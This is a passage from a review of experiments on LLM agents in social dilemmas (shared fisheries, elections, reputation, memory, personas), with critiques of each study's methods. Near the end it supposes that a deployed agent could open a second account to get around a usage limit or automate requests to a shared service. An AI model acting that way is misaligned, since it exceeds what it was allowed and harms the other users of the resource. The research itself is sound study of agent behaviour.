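| GPT-4.1, 8, truthful | 3.5 | 5.4 | 153 | 178 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 3.4 | 3.3 | 127 | 133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, truthful | 5.9 | 5.7 | 114 | 213 |
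| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 5.2 | 5.8 | 129 | 206 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, truthful | 1.0 | 5.6 | 100 | 161 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 1.0 | 3.1 | 100 | 134 |

Groups with elections caught more in all eight settings and lasted longer in six. Faulkner and colleagues report overall gains of 55.4% in catch and 128.6% in survival, but average catch and survival across the eight settings rise by only 43% and 58%. Averaging the eight percentage changes in survival instead gives about 122%, because this method gives much more weight to the groups of 20, whose survival increased several times over from a very low base.

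Leaders seem to have helped different models in different ways. Leaderless groups running Gemini preserved the lake but left most of the fish in it, so an agreed policy let them catch more. Leaderless groups of 20 running GPT-4.1 always emptied the lake in the first month. At the average growth rate, a full lake can recover only if each of the 20 agents takes no more than 2.5 tons, and a leader who names a limit saves the others from working it out.

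However, the groups with elections also included four candidates with personas, while the leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents. An altruistic candidate that catches very little leaves more fish in the lake even if nobody follows its policy. A better control would keep the same four candidates but hold no election.

Faulkner and colleagues also gave some groups a permanent leader, with neutral agents in all the other places. These averages cover the same eight settings:

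| Leadership | Months survived | Total catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 120 |
| Elected from a balanced slate | 4.7 | 175 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 5.5 | 188 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 5.3 | 170 |
| Permanent, individualist | 2.6 | 141 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than an elected one on both measures, so elections seem to help mainly by keeping bad leaders out. A developer who controls the leader's persona can make it prosocial, but an election is useful when the agents belong to different users and nobody knows their values in advance. Voting can also help without a leader, as it did in the fishing villages with hidden payoffs.

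A competitive leader did so much damage partly because it also fished. With GPT-4o and truthful prompts, it caught about 35 tons a month. The lake usually failed in the first month, so the seven neutral agents must have taken most of the other 65 tons. That is roughly 9 each, well above the sustainable 6.25, so they were overfishing too.

### A record of who can be trusted

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave every group the same mix of 20 agents, ten with a self-interested persona and ten with an altruistic one. The main runs used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

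After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner and scores the partner from −1 to 1, then does the same for itself. It also decides whether to stay connected to the partner and whether to gossip about it. An agent that hears gossip judges how credible it is before changing its own assessment. Agents in the control groups had the same personas and could remember past events and form connections, but they had no ratings or gossip.

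The agents faced three situations. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. In the second, residents decided whether to join a voluntary programme to save electricity, which would help the whole community but make their own homes less comfortable. The third was an investment game in which one agent proposed how to divide the proceeds and could later break its promise. The table gives the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

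| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation affected both personas. Without it, an average of about four of the 20 residents joined the electricity programme, so at least six of the ten altruists stayed out. With it, 17 residents joined, including at least seven of the ten self-interested ones. Reputation had a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma with two other models, raising cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

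In the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested agent has a good reason to protect its reputation. Defecting against a cooperator earns it 5 points instead of 3, but if cooperators then avoid it, it can play only with other defectors, earning 1 point per round. After two more rounds, it has 7 points, compared with 9 if it had kept cooperating. Ren and colleagues found that agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those with bad ones.

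Avoidance can't explain the electricity programme, though. A resident who loses all its connections still benefits when others use less electricity, so a resident with a bad reputation loses little more than conversation. The rating prompts may have changed its behaviour. Each agent has to assess its own reputation by its trustworthiness, competence and "inclination to help and cooperate with others", so a self-interested agent is regularly reminded to be helpful. The version without ratings removes both the self-assessments and the assessments of others, so it can't separate the effect of these reminders from the effect of being rated by others. An experimenter could do so by having agents rate only their partners.

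Gossip added two to four percentage points to what the ratings achieved. In the electricity programme, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so agents rarely used it to warn each other about free-riders. Ren and colleagues didn't include an agent that builds a good reputation to exploit later, which would be a harder test than an openly self-interested persona.

### When remembering makes things worse

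Agents could also avoid defectors without ratings, by remembering what each neighbour did. But in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), longer memories had the opposite effect.

Their simulation places 100 agents on a square of 500 by 500 units whose opposite edges connect. In each of 500 steps, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with everyone within 50 units, then chooses its next strategy and moves up to 20 units. The basic payoffs are 1 each for mutual cooperation and −1 each for mutual defection. If only one agent defects, it gets 2 and its partner gets −2. The simulation divides each payoff by one plus the distance between the two agents, so closer neighbours have a larger effect on an agent's score. An agent with no neighbours gets 0, which makes leaving better than staying near a defector.

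All the agents ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each received a score between 0 and 1 for every Big Five trait, drawn at random around an average of 0.5. Agents could always see their neighbours' current strategies. Hishiki and colleagues varied how many earlier encounters with each neighbour the prompt listed. They also ran a version without personality scores.

| Earlier encounters listed | Cooperation, with personalities | Neighbours, with personalities | Cooperation, without | Neighbours, without |
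|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 | 96% | 15.8 |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 | 83% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 | 75% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 | 51% | 7.1 |

Without memory, the agents gathered in large, stable clusters of cooperators. With one remembered encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing. With three, the agents with personalities spread out and nearly all of them defected. Placing 100 agents at random on this square would give each about 3.1 neighbours on average, so these agents were actively keeping apart.

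A longer record can prevent agents from recovering after a mistake. Suppose two agents each cooperate unless they see a defection by the other, and one defects by mistake. If each sees only the other's latest choice, they take turns defecting, and each cooperates half the time. If they see the last two choices, the first defection is still visible when the retaliation begins, and both soon defect permanently. Gemini's agents didn't follow such a strict rule, but their cooperation also fell most when the first past encounter was added to the current choice.

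Hishiki and colleagues offer a related explanation, that Gemini interprets its memories more negatively as they get longer. They used a separate language model to score the tone of sentences about the past in the agents' reasoning, from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. The average fell from 0.60 without memory to −0.24 when agents remembered three encounters. It also fell during the first 30 steps, from 0.49 to −0.09. They take this as evidence that the negativity comes from the model and not from the state the group ends up in, but some groups may already have had more defections to write about by then. Giving agents in different conditions the same history would be a better test.

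The effect of memory depended heavily on the personas. With three remembered encounters, cooperation was 51% when agents had no personality scores and only 8% when they had them. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that a few agents prone to defection, such as disagreeable or neurotic ones, start the distrust that memory then sustains. With one remembered encounter, more agreeable agents cooperated more (r = 0.55), and more neurotic ones somewhat less (r = −0.23).

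The experiment shows that adding personalities made memory more harmful, but not that the differences between personalities were responsible, because it had no control population in which every agent scored 0.5 on every trait. Mentioning neuroticism in the prompt could make an agent more cautious even if all the agents had the same score. The version without personalities also had only three runs per memory length, compared with ten for the main version.

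It is unclear whether another model would react to memory in the same way. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite trend with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Gemma agents cooperated only about 28% of the time without memory, and more with longer memories. The revised version omits these results pending further validation.

### Which rules protect the cooperators?

A rule can raise average cooperation in a group and still leave cooperators with much less than the agents that exploit them. In Faulkner and colleagues' elections, for example, altruistic candidates in groups with a balanced slate caught an average of 2.4 tons a month across the eight settings, while competitive candidates caught 11.7. The competitive candidate caught at least twice as much as the altruist in every setting. So the lake lasted longer partly because altruists left fish for others to take.

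Elections restrained competitive agents to some extent. With GPT-4o and truthful prompts, a competitive candidate caught about 11 tons a month, a third of what it took as a permanent leader. But agents faced no penalty for ignoring the winner's policy.

Making contributions public also helped in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but generous players still couldn't withhold the benefits from those who gave less.

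Punishment discourages defection by reducing defectors' payoffs, but it doesn't protect all cooperators equally. When moralists are present, an easy-going cooperator can lose more to fines than a moralist spends on punishing everyone, which favours agents that enforce cooperation over those that only cooperate.

Reputation offers cooperators the best protection when agents play in pairs, because a cooperator can stop playing with a defector without losing anything. Ren and colleagues report how often agents cooperated but not what each persona earned, so this protection is inferred from the fact that agents with bad reputations became isolated. Memory also let Gemini's agents avoid defectors. Most of them began defecting too, which protected them from exploitation but left very few agents cooperating.

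Leaving doesn't help an agent that depends on a shared lake, because the overfishers can take whatever it doesn't catch. A limit on each agent's catch, like the one in Willis and colleagues' common-pool game, would protect it better. The elected leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' study could only recommend such a limit.

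## What can these simulations show about real groups of agents or people?

A catch limit that protects cooperators in a simulated lake may not work elsewhere, and the evidence needed to test this depends on whether the simulation represents deployed agents or people. A developer who wants to predict how deployed agents will behave needs to simulate the same models under similar instructions, whether or not they behave like people. A social scientist who uses agents in place of human participants needs them to behave like people, and several researchers have checked whether they do by having agents play games that people had already played.

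### A population without free-riders

Personas would matter less to social scientists if a model's agents already differed from each other as people do. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) tested 540 agents without personas. Each ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon's Nova Pro. In groups of four, the agents requested between 0 and 36 units from a shared stock of materials in each of eight periods. Afterwards, each agent stated how much it would request at ten levels of the others' average request, a method economists use to sort people into types.

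In the basic version, 92% of Claude's agents, 95% of Nova's and all of Llama's were of one type, which takes less when the others take more. None were free-riders, who always take the maximum. In the human experiment that Downes and colleagues use for comparison, about 30% of people were free-riders.

In another version, each agent had a reserve of 50 units, gave up 20 per period and dropped out if the reserve reached zero. Only 51% of Nova's agents then belonged to the main type and 27% took more when the others did, but there were still no free-riders.

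However, the game contained no real dilemma, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. Agents always received what they requested, even if the stock had run out, so taking the maximum harmed nobody. The absence of free-riders therefore isn't evidence that the models would resist a real temptation. The agents seem to have acted as if the common stock were scarce. An agent needed an average of 13.75 units per period to survive all eight periods, but Claude's agents requested only 13.4 on average, and 13 of the 60 ran out. An agent that believed its prompt might reasonably request this little.

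The comparison with people is also inexact. Downes and colleagues treat the main type as equivalent to a human conditional cooperator, but a conditional cooperator gives less when others give less. The matching agent in these simulations would take more when others take more, and at most 3% of each model's agents did so in the basic version. The agents may therefore differ from people even more than the lack of free-riders suggests.

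The agents' actions also differed from their stated plans. In the last period of the basic version, Claude's agents requested 17.7 units more than their average in the middle of the game.

### Matching the group but not its members

A simulation can get a group's average right even if the individual agents don't behave like people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2012 experiment with LLM agents. In the original, hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. If two neighbours cooperated, they earned 7 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything.

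One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other an irregular network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the connections changed at random every round. The table compares people with agents running Llama 4. The spread is the standard deviation of the players' individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Network | People, average cooperation | People, spread | Agents, average cooperation | Agents, spread |
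|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Irregular, fixed | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Irregular, changing | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The agents' averages were within 10 points of the human ones, and their cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. But in three of the four conditions, the agents' spread was less than half as wide as the human spread. The match in averages is also less impressive because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models on the fixed grid and chose the one closest to the human result.

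They then replaced some of the agents on the fixed grid with players that chose at random. To compare the population with people, they ranked the players in each group by how often they cooperated, then averaged the gaps between players of the same rank. The average gap fell from 0.101 without random players to 0.037 when half the players were random, the lowest of any share they tested.

This doesn't mean that half of all people play at random, because random players improve the match partly by raising an average that was too low. The distance depends on the average as well as the spread, and the difference in averages alone would keep it at 0.077 or more. Random players cooperate half the time, so if Llama's other agents had continued to cooperate 29% of the time, a half-random population would have averaged about 40%, close to the human 37%.

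Agents' responses to their neighbours matched people's less well. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that the probability that agents who had just cooperated would do so again typically differed from people's by about 0.40. The error fell to 0.035 when 90% of the players chose at random. But random players ignore their neighbours, so this close match can't mean that the simulation captured how people respond to theirs.

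### Personas taken from real people

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also told agents that they were high school students, what their gender was, or both, and found no clear difference. These facts are weak evidence of how someone shares money, which social value orientation measures directly. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used the orientations of real participants as personas in a centipede game.

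In this game, two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes most of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. The first player can take 30 points immediately, leaving 10 for the other. If the first player passes and the second takes, the first gets only 20. If both pass, the first can take 90. If nobody takes the pot within six turns, both players get nothing in one version of the game and equal shares in the other.

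About 160 people had played each version. Saponara and colleagues gave eight models the 56 different sets of answers that these people had given on Murphy and colleagues' test, and weighted the results by how common each set was. They compared how likely the models and the people were to take the pot at each turn. Adding personas reduced the models' average error by 36% in the equal-shares version and 25% in the other, with a largest reduction of 70%. More prosocial personas generally took the pot less often, as more prosocial people do.

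The remaining errors were large. In the version that can end with nothing, an agent that flips a coin at every turn would match people better than six of the eight models did, even when those models had personas. GPT-5.4 Mini was one of the two exceptions, and it also matched people best in the equal-shares version. But its success rate on a test of whether it understood the game was below 23%, so a model can match people's choices without understanding the game well.

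The prompt also contains much of the answer. It lists the choices on the orientation test, names the resulting orientation and includes an instruction that the model "must act accordingly". The improvement shows that models can choose roughly suitable moves when given an orientation, but not that they have one of their own. When models had no persona, their answers on the orientation test changed with the order of the options and didn't predict how they played.

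### When agents need to choose differently

Variety also matters when players do better by choosing different actions. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city or a colour. Some were rewarded for matching another player's answer and some for giving a different one, while others only had to give a valid answer. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

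| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% |

Ballestero and colleagues then gave 14 of the models 50 personas, based on the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. The personas moved the models' results closer to people's, but copies of the same model still agreed far more often than people did when the task was to differ. Across all pairs of models, personas didn't help agents differ and made it harder for them to match.

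The models could list enough possible answers for their choices to differ. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time. A developer who wants agents to give different answers could therefore ask them to choose at random instead of inventing biographies for them.

Both players in this task want the same outcome, so it doesn't measure selfishness. But similar agents could have the same difficulty in a collective-risk dilemma where only half the group needs to contribute, because they may all contribute or all hold back.

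### Do personas add variety or stereotypes?

The argument for personas is that identical prompts produce populations that are too uniform. Downes and colleagues consider this a serious alternative to their own explanation, that a model trained to predict text has nothing at stake in the game. Varied personas should produce some free-riders if the uniformity comes from the model repeating its most likely response, but not if it comes from the lack of stakes.

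A few words in a prompt made most of Willis and colleagues' Selfish strategies defect, which is evidence against the strong form of the stakes argument. The argument may still hold for personas that don't mention selfishness. For example, a student's biography made little difference in the network experiment.

The argument against personas is that the variety they add to a group of agents can be false. Saponara and colleagues cite a warning by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) that models standing in for people can misportray identity groups and make their members seem alike. Value prompts carry a similar risk, since the researcher decides what a selfish person is like and every agent with that prompt then plays the part. The mix of personas can also be wrong. In Faulkner and colleagues' balanced elections, competitive candidates were far more common than competitive people were among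 the students tested by Murphy and colleagues.

Saponara and colleagues' results support using personas that describe a trait relevant to the game and appear in the same proportions as among real people. However, the study compared whole populations. Two people with the same orientation may play quite differently, and a good match in the averages can hide this. The method can also reduce the need for new human data only after some has been collected.

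In a harder test, researchers would measure people's orientations, use them to predict each person's choices in an unfamiliar game, and then compare the person's actual choices with those of the matching agent. Until personas pass such a test, a mixed group of agents is better suited to exploring how selfish and prosocial strategies interact than to estimating how many people would cooperate.

### Do agents adjust to their circumstances?

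The agents' lack of personal stakes is a weaker objection when the aim is to predict how deployed agents will behave. An assistant can overload a shared service because its user asked for fast results, whether or not it has interests. It matters more whether the assistant would change its behaviour when the incentives change.

Huynh and colleagues tested this by varying the risk in their collective-risk dilemma while six copies of one model played together. If each player contributes its fair share of 20 units, the group reaches its target and everyone keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes and the risk of losing everything is 10%, each player keeps 36 units on average. At this risk, contributing the fair share therefore leaves each player with 44% less than if nobody contributed. Contributing is better for the group only when the risk is above 50%.

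Four of the five models contributed about the fair share at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk, although this only cost them money. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

The prompt may have encouraged this, since it contained the term "climate account" for the pool, a statement that the group "must" reach the target, and two hints at an equal split. But neutral wording made little difference. Telling agents that only their own payoff mattered did reduce most models' contributions when there was no risk. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk.

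These models often responded more to an explicit instruction about whose payoff counts than to the size of the risk. That makes experiments on instructions relevant to deployment, but it also means a simulation with one set of payoffs can't show what agents would do under another. Willis and colleagues' use of strategies fixed as code may be less unrealistic than it seems, because Huynh and colleagues' agents mostly kept to a default even though they saw the full history every round.

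### What the simulations leave out

The most important thing these simulations leave out is real instructions. Users rarely tell an assistant to be selfish or altruistic. They are more likely to give it a task, a budget and a deadline, and may not mention other users at all. An instruction such as "Get this done as fast as possible" can lead an assistant to act selfishly without describing a selfish personality. To apply a threshold such as 40% Collective, a developer would first have to decide which requests count as collective, and then estimate how common they are.

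It is also unclear how varied agents would be in real use. Ballestero and colleagues cite a bargaining study by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), which found no evidence that interactions through AI agents were more uniform than those between people. But they cite field evidence from Cao, Wang and Yang (2026) that access to generative AI made behaviour in cryptocurrency markets more uniform. Neither setting involves a shared resource, so the findings don't show whether agents with different users would overuse one.

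Deployed agents may also have tools that give them options missing from most of the simulations, where an agent can only choose how much to contribute or harvest. An agent with access to a real service might open a second account to get around a usage limit, or write a program that sends requests automatically. It could also use tools to help the group, for instance by checking whether the service is busy and waiting if it is.

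Communication can also change the outcome, though its effect varies by model. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) describes a simulation in which 225 agents without personas chose among nine neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood was most pleasant when half full, so an even spread was best for everyone, but an agent could do better for itself by leaving a quiet neighbourhood for a slightly crowded one. Agents using OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini mostly put themselves first, but became significantly more altruistic when they could post on a shared message board.

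Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 consistently put the whole population first. Li and colleagues call this an inherent tendency, but they prompted every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the total. The models do differ, though some of the altruism may have come from the prompt.

Consequences that carry over from one period to the next can affect an agent's behavior even if it has no interests of its own. When Downes and colleagues gave agents a reserve that could run out, Llama's agents said they would take about 12 units less if the others took little. A budget might affect a deployed agent similarly. But the reserve also gave the agents a new calculation to do and regular feedback, so the threat of removal may not have caused the change.

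Finally, a deployed agent may move between groups. In Hu and colleagues' test, experience with generous partners mostly failed to carry over to interactions with strangers, so good results in one team don't guarantee good behaviour in the next.

To check a simulation against real use, a developer would need records of each agent's instructions, its actions and the state of the resource over time. Usage totals wouldn't be enough, because an agent that uses a lot may have been instructed to act selfishly or may have a larger task.

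### Weaknesses the experiments share

Many of the experiments have too few runs to support precise conclusions. Piatti and colleagues' simulated fishery, for example, survived all five runs with a greedy newcomer. Even if the true failure rate were 45%, this would happen about 5% of the time. A large number of agents, such as the 540 in Downes and colleagues' 135 groups, doesn't solve this, because agents in the same group influence each other.

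Most of the models are also small or inexpensive. Qiu used models with three and four billion parameters, and Jung and colleagues used models with seven to twelve billion. Huynh and colleagues chose inexpensive commercial models because companies may prefer them when they need many agents. But a more capable model might adapt better to its partners or find better ways to exploit them.

Some prompts nearly dictate the agent's action. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues told their diners which meal to order, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues told their greedy agent to deplete the resource. Such experiments can show what happens when agents carry out a strategy, but not whether a persona would lead them to choose it.

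Models may also recognise the games, because their training data contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make this less likely, but the payoffs were still visible. One fishery simulation went further by concealing the payoff formulas.

The choice of model often matters more than the group's composition. In that fishery, when regrowth was fast, the choice of model affected survival far more than composition did. The nine models that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested also cooperated at very different rates in the same game. A threshold found with one model is therefore a poor guide to another model's threshold, and developers should test the model they plan to use.

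### Separating the persona from the group

An agent with a selfish persona may defect because it associates the word "selfish" with defection, because it has worked out that defection gives it a higher payoff, or because the other agents defect. A better experiment would vary the persona, the payoffs and the group's behaviour independently.

One language-model agent could play a public goods game with three scripted partners. The agent would have a selfish persona, a prosocial persona or none, and each persona would have several wordings that don't mention contributing. The partners would contribute in 80% of the first ten rounds, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. In half the runs, they would start and end at 20% instead, with 80% in the middle. The return to the original level would show whether a change in the agent's behaviour was temporary.

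The multiplier would be either 2, which makes contributing a loss in a group of four, or 5. With a multiplier of 5, a contributor gets back 1.25 units for each unit it pays in, so even a selfish player should contribute, whatever the others do. The possible explanations then predict different results:

| What determines the agent's choices | Different persona, same partners | Same persona, different partners | Selfish persona, multiplier of 5 instead of 2 |
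|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of the persona | Contributions change | No change | Still defects |
| The partners' behaviour | No change | Contributions change | No change |
| The persona's goals, applied to the payoffs | Contributions change, mainly with a multiplier of 2 | Contributions may change | Contributes |
| A habit of the model | No change | No change | No change |

Real agents may combine these, so the experiment would need enough runs to measure the size of each effect. If the contribution rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 9 points, compared with 2.5 points for 64 runs.

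The next step would be to replace the scripts with agents running the same model and vary the share of selfish personas. Researchers could predict how these mixed groups would do from how each persona had responded to the levels of cooperation it met in the first experiment. If the predictions failed, something else about playing with live agents must matter, such as an agent's ability to change what its partners do next.
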